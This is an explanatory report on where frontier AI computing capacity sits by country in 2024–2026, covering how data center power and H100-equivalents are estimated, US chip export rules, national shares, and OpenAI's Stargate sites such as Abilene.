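# Where frontier AI computing capacity is located, by country, 2024–2026

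## How AI computing capacity is measured and assigned to a country

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on very large numbers of specialized chips in AI data centers. An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that are filled with chips made for AI and share a hardware owner or operator. The country where it stands is the host country. The chip owner may use the chips itself or rent them to a tenant, a company that runs its own models there. A frontier developer, a company that trains models among the most capable of their time, can therefore depend on a country where it owns nothing. The companies that build data centers on the largest scale, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers. Meta builds mainly for its own use, while the other four are also large cloud companies, which sell computing services from named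 locations called cloud regions. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

Location matters because the host government has the most direct power over a site. Its courts can order a search or a closure, and its regulators can limit the electricity supply. A war in the host country can also damage the buildings. The home countries of the chip owner and the tenant can regulate or sanction those companies, and the chip supplier's home country can block chip exports. US controls also cover later transfers inside a foreign country, including a change of user, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

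Both the United Arab Emirates and the United States have some control over Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could cut the site's power, and the US government could stop the next shipment of chips. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the Stargate data center program in January 2025, and OpenAI later used the name for projects abroad. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, lists the Emirati technology company G42 as the likely owner of the chips. The user, OpenAI, and the chip supplier, Nvidia, are both American companies. A count by host country assigns the whole site to the United Arab Emirates and a count by tenant assigns it to the United States, and both are correct.

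### Units and states

IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 50%. The two are easily confused in press releases. If a company promises 1 GW of facility power, only about 670 to 830 MW is available for computing. Both figures describe capacity. Average consumption is lower, at 60 to 80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

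Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than watts, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines peak performance as operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use as far as the organization knows. One H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of these per second, so a site with a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second has about 81,000 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so two sites with the same H100e may perform differently in practice.

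Training creates a model by computing on data, and inference runs the finished model for users. The same data center can do both, so a capacity figure alone does not show which it is used for.

A site is operational if it is running chips now, under construction if builders are visibly at work, and announced if it has only been promised. This distinction affects country totals more than the choice of unit does, because a government or company can announce several gigawatts in a day. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

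### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Few owners publish the number of chips in a building, so Epoch AI relies on outside evidence. Its analysts first locate the site using company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. They sometimes find one data center while looking for another, as when a search for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, led them to Amazon and Microsoft buildings nearby.

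Researchers then look for the data center's exact location in satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs appeared. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or finer.

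Air quality permits can help estimate a data center's peak power demand where other data is missing. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so owners in the United States normally need a permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. This method is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where owners increasingly install less backup than the full load would require.

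Next comes the power model. The analysts fitted it to specifications for hundreds of cooling products, and it converts the type of equipment, the number and diameter of fans and the floor area into cooling capacity. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The analysts assume a peak overhead ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless they have evidence for another value. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure.

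The last step converts power into a number of chips. The analysts use the chip type and number if the owner has disclosed them. Otherwise, they infer the type from the owner's known purchases and the opening date, assuming that chips start work about three months after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. They then divide IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network equipment. For recent Nvidia systems, this is about 1.74 times the chip's own draw. Finally, they multiply the number of chips by the performance of each to get the capacity in H100e.

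The cooling model's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The worst errors come from misreading a photograph. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size.

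### Power and computing capacity give different rankings

The choice between megawatts and H100e can change which country ranks higher. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, with 170 MW of IT power in operation and an estimated 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 253,000 H100e from 200 MW in December 2026. The table also includes the next step in Horinger's expansion and two large American sites from Epoch AI's main list, Stargate Abilene in Texas and New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

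| Site | Host country | Status of the figure | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | China | Operational | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Horinger, late December 2026 | China | Projected | 216 | 104,000 | 481 |
| Stargate UAE, December 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Projected | 200 | 253,000 | 1,265 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Operational | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
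| New Carlisle | United States | Operational | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, would have about 2.7 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger. Most of the gap presumably comes from the chips, because Horinger runs Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, while the Stargate UAE estimate assumes recent Nvidia models. Some of it may come from empty racks, because Epoch AI lowers its chip numbers for Horinger to match a reported occupancy of about 76% in the area.

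If both December projections hold, the Chinese site will have slightly more power than the Emirati one but about 41% of its computing capacity. Ranked on these sites alone, China would come ahead of the Emirates by power but behind it by computing capacity. Similarly, of the two American sites, New Carlisle has more power but fewer H100e than Abilene.

Counting only running capacity changes the order again. When Epoch AI updated its Stargate UAE profile on November 18, 2026, it listed the site's current capacity as zero. Epoch's latest high-resolution image of the site was a year old, and its analysts had estimated the opening date, December 1, by comparing the buildings' progress with that of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The evidence for Horinger's 170 MW is much stronger, because images from August 2026 showed finished buildings and the colored streaks that spinning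 fans leave in satellite photographs.

Power is usually the more reliable of the two measures because it can be estimated more directly from images of a site, while H100e also depends on a judgment about chips that no outsider has counted. But H100e is closer to the computing capacity a developer gets from the site. Comparing China with countries that can buy Nvidia's newest chips will be misleading if the comparison uses power alone.

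### How much of the world the estimates cover

Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with a database of 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By December 2026, the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%.

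The total in that calculation comes from a separate count of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the organization builds this count from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports on Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales figures show roughly how many chips exist, but not which country each chip is in. About half of the world's capacity therefore cannot be matched to a site, although its size can be estimated reasonably well.

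Most of the covered sites are in the United States, but the American share of the database is not a reliable measure of the American share of world capacity. Some of the imbalance comes from the search method, because many American local governments put permits online, while practice elsewhere varies widely. Epoch AI partly compensates by accepting smaller sites abroad. Some American capacity is also missing. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Data centers below 100 MW are also easy to miss in any country, and together they could hold a good deal of capacity.

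A developer's computing capacity is harder to establish than a country's. When analysts find a data center, they know which country it is in, but who uses it and how much they use often remain secret, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon under contracts that rarely name every site.

### US rules on where chips may go

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so US export law strongly influences which countries can host them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licenses, which permit advanced AI chips to be shipped to a given buyer or country.

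The controls in force in 2024 came from rules that BIS wrote between October 2022 and December 2024. As Kirkland & Ellis summarize them, exporters needed a license for China, other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), and certain countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. They also needed one for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS generally presumed denial for the embargoed countries, Macau and their companies, and approval for the rest.

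Approval to export chips could still be slow. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came under U.S. chip export controls in 2023, and Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes months of negotiation before the Emirati company G42 got Nvidia chips. In return, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei technology and took Microsoft as a partner.

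In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace such bargaining with a worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule, which placed countries in three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would have kept nearly unrestricted access, while a group of adversaries, including China, would have stayed shut out. Every other country would have faced a cap for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of chip performance, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about five times that amount.

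A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington, and a company such as G42 could apply for a special status, with security conditions, that excluded its imports from the national count. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build in most countries. In exchange, the Carnegie Endowment explains, they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. No other US measure of the period would have regulated the location of AI computing so directly.

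Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Industry opponents argued that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that China could not yet export AI chips in quantity, and Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center abroad with its own advanced chips. The two sides mainly disagreed about how soon that would change.

The rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. The text remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that it was still legally in effect.

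For the next eighteen months BIS returned to the older controls, and access depended on individual licenses and deals between governments. Policy toward China loosened in one respect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. From January 15, 2026, BIS would consider chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China case by case instead of presuming denial. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several conditions, including that total exports, measured by computing performance, may not exceed half of what is shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

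BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies operating abroad have needed a license for chips since November 2023, wherever they are located. But BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent access to chips in a third country that it could not have bought.

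BIS narrowed that opening on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the diffusion rule and adds a license requirement for chips going to data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS reviews license applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP at one data center or across several linked ones. That is only about 760 H100s by the conversion used for the diffusion rule's cap.

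The main requirements as of early December 2026 are these:

| Destination or customer | US license requirement for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes |
| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever they operate | Yes |
| Certain other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
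| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, with an exemption for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting |
| Data centers anywhere that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |
| Most other countries, including Britain and Norway | No, unless the customer or its use of the chips triggers one of the rules above |

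Data centers that already served such Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so its terms may change.

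## National shares of the world's AI computing capacity

The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. China is second, with an estimated 5–15%, and every other country appears to have less. Researchers estimate these shares mainly by listing known machines and by tracking chips across borders. Both methods leave large gaps, but not large enough to change the conclusion that the United States has most of the capacity.

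### Known machines in early 2025

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) added up the performance of 470 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. They had compiled a dataset of about 500 systems that started work between 2019 and early 2025, though the 470 used for the country shares include some from before 2019. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. They found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers, then looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand.

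The dataset closed in early March 2025, so these shares are nearly as accurate for the end of 2024. Epoch AI, which three of the four authors worked with, gave the same figures for May 2025.

Germany, Japan and Britain, long important in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares by 2025. The main reason is that ownership moved from the public sector to companies, and most of the companies building at this scale are American. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their largest systems grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the public sector. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 AI chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

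Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so their national shares are right only if the missing 80 to 90% is distributed similarly, which they believe is broadly the case. Among the known gaps, Google publishes little about where it uses its own chips, which probably lowers the estimated American share, and Chinese owners are often secretive, which lowers the estimated Chinese share. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

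Outsiders cannot check the 15% closely either. To protect its sources, Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese systems from the public version of its dataset and rounded their specifications to one significant figure. It has since retired the dataset in favor of its database of data centers.

Later publications often repeat the 75% figure, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share at around 75% in 2025 and the European Union's below 5%. But it cites Epoch AI for its statement that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters, so it is not an independent measurement.

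### Following the chips

Trade records offer a more independent check because analysts can use them without locating individual data centers. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an estimate that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic chip production. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

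Customs records are incomplete. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The estimate also totals several years of deliveries rather than counting the chips running today.

The available evidence does not show whether the American share rose or fell between 2024 and 2026. The earlier estimate, 75%, describes a sample of machines at one date, while the later estimate, 72%, describes a flow of chips since 2022. Either could be off by more than three percentage points. A large change seems unlikely, because two such different methods gave similar results.

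Globaia (2026), which publishes a chart and a copy of Epoch AI's site data, puts the tracked sites' total capacity at about 0.8 million H100e in January 2024, 2.3 million in January 2025, 6.9 million in January 2026 and 13.9 million in September 2026. These figures somewhat exaggerate world growth, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and Globaia interpolates linearly between observations. Even so, a country must have added many times its initial capacity just to keep its share.

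### The largest sites and where they stand

Epoch AI tracked 99 sites in late November 2026. The same five had the most power and the most computing capacity, and all five were in the United States.

| Site | State | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
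| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have 4.4 GW, or 28% of the total power at the 99 sites. The last two are so close in H100e that their ranking is not meaningful.

The largest known AI site has also been in the United States since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, led with about 80,000 H100e. The capacity of the largest site Epoch AI observed doubled about every seven months up to June 2026, or 3.3-fold growth a year. When the analysts randomly varied the underlying estimates to simulate errors in them, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

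Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed a larger site outside the United States. In June 2026, the largest running site it knew of abroad was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e. The largest known site overall, Prometheus in the United States, had 760,000, so an unknown foreign site would have needed to be nearly three times the size of DayOne Nusajaya to exceed it. All the sites that Epoch AI expected to set records through early 2028 were also American.

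The US states with the most tracked sites are Texas (15), Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). These counts are a poor guide to capacity, since three of the five largest sites are outside these states, in Tennessee, Indiana and Georgia.

AI computing is also distributed differently from older cloud computing. In TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, Northern Virginia is still the largest market for hyperscale data centers, with nearly 12% of world capacity and about 250 data centers in Loudoun County alone. This ranking covers hyperscale markets, which include ordinary cloud services such as storage and web hosting, despite the headline's reference to AI data centers. Epoch AI's list of AI sites includes twice as many in Texas as in Virginia. TechRadar reports that Texas is also catching up in hyperscale capacity, with growth of 71% compared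 with 36% worldwide.

### Adding up the sites by country

Epoch AI's table for June 11, 2026 lists 39 running sites with a combined capacity of 7.7 million H100e. Summing the sites by country gives the United States 93% of that capacity, Malaysia 4%, China 2%, Indonesia 1% and Portugal less than 1%. Each country other than the United States has only one site in the table, so one new building in Johor Bahru could change Malaysia's share by several points. Malaysia's lead over China is almost certainly an artifact of how Epoch searched for sites.

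GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note for investors, nevertheless describes America as "now home to 93% of global AI compute capacity". It names no source, but the figure matches the American share of Epoch AI's tracked sites. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook Epoch AI's sample for the world total.

The site data give a minimum for the American share of world capacity. Epoch AI's sites held an estimated 46% of the world total in December 2026. If 93% of that capacity was still in the United States, the tracked American sites alone had about 43% of the world total, and the country would host less than half only if it had under 13% of the capacity Epoch AI has not found. The American share of the December list is probably lower than 93%, since Epoch AI has been adding foreign sites. If it was 85%, the United States would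 fall below half only if it had less than about a fifth of the untracked capacity.

If coverage was only 30%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the United States again held 93% of the tracked capacity, it would need just under a third of the untracked capacity for a majority of the world total. It is still hard to believe that the American share is lower than that, because the untracked part includes Amazon's standard buildings and many smaller American data centers. An American majority therefore follows from the site data alone. The more precise figure of three-quarters depends on the trade records and the 2025 dataset.

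### How large China's share is

Estimates for China vary much more, partly because they use different units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, takes China's current share from Epoch AI's data on chip owners. That share is about 11% measured in gigawatts but about 5% measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

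| Basis of the estimate | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Trade and production records (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chip ownership, by power (Europe 2031) | 2026 | Not given | About 11% |
| Chip ownership, by H100e (Europe 2031) | 2026 | Not given | About 5% |
| Tracked sites (sum of Epoch AI's data) | June 2026 | 93% | 2% |

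Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100e, or about 10% of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. If the rest of China's total stays the same, the low and high smuggling estimates give shares of about 8% and 14%.

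Analysts can misjudge what a Chinese data center contains even after they have found it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's table listed Alibaba's Zhangbei data center, northwest of Beijing, at about 130,000 H100e. Globaia's copy of the data from early September lists the same buildings at 32,000. The later figure is based on the assumption that they hold about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Most of the revision presumably comes from a change in the assumed chips. On the June totals, this correction alone would cut China's share of the tracked sites from 1.7% to 0.4%.

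The bigger problem is that only three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. China's second place is still fairly secure, because even 5% of the chips sold through 2025 would be about a million H100e, more than three times the June capacity of the Malaysian site that put Malaysia ahead in the tally. But China's share could be 5% or 15%, and the data are not good enough to determine which is right.

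### Europe, the rest of the world and announced capacity

Europe 2031 puts Europe's current share at roughly 5%, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Its database of European AI data centers of 10 MW or more indicates about 2 GW of capacity by the end of 2026. Europe 2031 acknowledges that no complete public list exists and that the database may be missing some sites.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which had about 690,000 H100e in the spring of 2026. A 5% European share of the chips sold worldwide through 2025 would be about a million H100e. Both the comparison and the 5% estimate can be right if smaller or unreported sites hold a good part of Europe's capacity. Otherwise, the 5% is too high.

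Phillips-Robins and colleagues also list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The listing for Australia was soon out of date. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data includes a Melbourne site of the company Firmus with 18,400 Nvidia chips, or about 46,000 H100e, which Epoch AI estimates began operating in August 2026. The site has 41 MW of IT power, about a thirtieth as much as Colossus 2.

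The distribution looks very different when announced projects are counted. In Epoch AI's older cluster dataset, which included planned systems, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi tied for the highest estimated capacity with a campus of the same size that Meta was rumored to be considering. A 3 GW project in South Korea and a 1.5 GW project in Saudi Arabia ranked just below. Epoch AI called its performance figures for these entries very rough because they were based on little more than the promised power and completion year. By promised power, the United Arab Emirates would have tied with the United States for the largest single site, even though the Abu Dhabi campus had no running chips at the time.

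Even if most of these plans go ahead, the American lead shrinks only slowly. Europe 2031's main forecast assumes that developers complete most of the announced European projects, and that world capacity grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW in 2031. Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5% by 2031, even though its capacity reaches almost 21 GW. The United States has a little under 70% that year, China around 15%, and all other countries outside Europe together about 11%.

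For that third group, the forecasters count almost 24 GW of very large announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. They think multi-gigawatt projects are more likely to fail there than in the United States or Europe. It is also hard for a host country to gain share in a market forecast to grow more than tenfold in five years. The 24 GW is equivalent to most of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, but only about 6% of the capacity forecast for 2031.

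### Where chips run, who owns them and who pays

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its analysts added up chips by buyer. They do not capture every owner, and their coverage before 2023 is weaker, so the size of the increase is less certain than the five companies' high share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Google alone has about a quarter of world capacity.

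The five companies' 71% share is close to the 72% estimated for the United States from trade records, but the first figure measures ownership and the second measures location. The 71% excludes American owners such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, so the share owned by all American companies must be higher. It also includes chips that the five companies run abroad, such as the about 84,000 H100e at Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia. American companies therefore probably own a larger share of the world's capacity than the United States hosts.

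Nvidia's revenue by country is a misleading guide to where chips are located, because it can reflect where the customer is based or receives the bill. If Nvidia billed Oracle in the United States for chips that Oracle installed in Batam, Indonesia, the sale would count as American. A sale to a company that assembles servers in a third country would also distort the figures, because the finished machines may go anywhere. Nvidia's revenue also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which fill many of the largest American sites.

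Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so the users of computing capacity may be from a different country than its owners. At Sines in Portugal, the British neocloud Nscale owns the chips and the American company Microsoft uses them. Foreign users also rent capacity in the United States. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 alongside Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner, an American site where the neocloud Fluidstack owns the chips.

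## OpenAI: Stargate campuses in the United States and plans abroad

OpenAI rents most of the chips it uses. Outsiders know more about its size than about any other frontier developer's because it has published its total capacity for several years, but it has not published a breakdown by country. Almost all the operating sites that analysts have linked to it are in the United States. Of its Stargate projects abroad, only the one in Abu Dhabi is known to be close to opening, and OpenAI has dropped or paused those in Norway and Britain.

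### Total capacity

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer, Friar (2026). Revenue grew at almost the same rate as capacity, from an annual rate of $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026).

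Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these totals into computing capacity by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips for each year.

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | Disclosed power, estimated H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | Disclosed power, estimated H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | Disclosed power, estimated H100e |
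| 2026 | 5–6 | Not estimated | Outside forecasts |

The 2025 figure was 11 to 14% of the world's running AI capacity, depending on whether chips take three or six months to enter use after they are sold. It probably excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that these would add about 25% to the figure, and at most 50%.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a total for 2026. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW, which would mean another year of roughly threefold growth. OpenAI's spending plans fit that pace. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts.

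Much larger numbers in the news refer to contracts and plans. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 GW of capacity. That was about 16 times the capacity it had running at the end of that year. In April 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States, originally set for 2029. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), it had signed contracts for that amount, but most of the data centers did not exist yet. The earlier 30 GW presumably included agreements to buy chips for which OpenAI had not yet found sites.

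### Suppliers and where their chips stood

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI's 0.6 GW in 2024 was in Microsoft's own data centers or those of companies Microsoft rented from. Microsoft was still the primary provider in September 2025, when OpenAI was adding other suppliers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*.

Few of those early buildings are known. Epoch AI labels its identification of a site's users as confident, likely or speculative, and Globaia's copy of the data from September 2026 keeps the labels. One speculative match is Project Osmium, a Microsoft site in Cumming, Iowa, which had 95 MW of IT power by mid-2023 and 190 MW from March 2025. A likely match is Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, which had about 58,000 H100 chips from January 2025. These would need about 85 MW if each chip used as much power as Epoch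 AI assumes for a similar Microsoft site in San Antonio.

Two much larger sites opened in the fall of 2025. Oracle began running chips for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in September, and Microsoft opened the first half of its Fairwater campus near Atlanta in October. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the Atlanta campus's likely users.

OpenAI also rents computing capacity from CoreWeave, but which buildings it uses is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's data link OpenAI to CoreWeave sites in Virginia, Georgia, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Norway, but Epoch labels all of these links speculative. The Norwegian site, at Øvrebø in southern Norway, has had 42 MW since July 2025 and is separate from the Stargate Norway project.

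Google became a supplier to OpenAI in 2025, and Amazon signed a contract in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* reports that Amazon's contract was for 2 GW and counted toward the 10 GW goal for the United States, so this capacity should be located there. In November 2026 OpenAI added TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) puts that contract at 457 MW over six years.

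Having several suppliers makes OpenAI less dependent on any one company but does little to reduce its dependence on the United States, since Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and TensorWave are all under US jurisdiction wherever they build.

### Abilene

Abilene is the only Stargate site in the United States known to be running. The data center company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were operational by November 1, 2026, with 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100 equivalents. The estimated cost is $31.2 billion.

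Satellite images show workers clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced. The site already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, enough for two buildings, and the builders later added a 1 GW substation. They also built a power plant with ten gas turbines, and the campus now uses both gas power and the grid.

Oracle started delivering server racks in June 2025. Each building adds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 103 MW of IT power to the site.

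| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | Satellite images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
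| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Pace of earlier construction |

An outside observer can easily count a building as running before it is. Buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene looked finished in an image from March 24, 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) initially treated them as running. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which meant that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI corrected its article the next day and moved the start date for the other two to late May. The March image had shown far fewer cars outside the new buildings than outside the old ones, which suggested that the new ones were not yet running.

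Oracle has confirmed 618 MW. On its September earnings call, an executive said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings.

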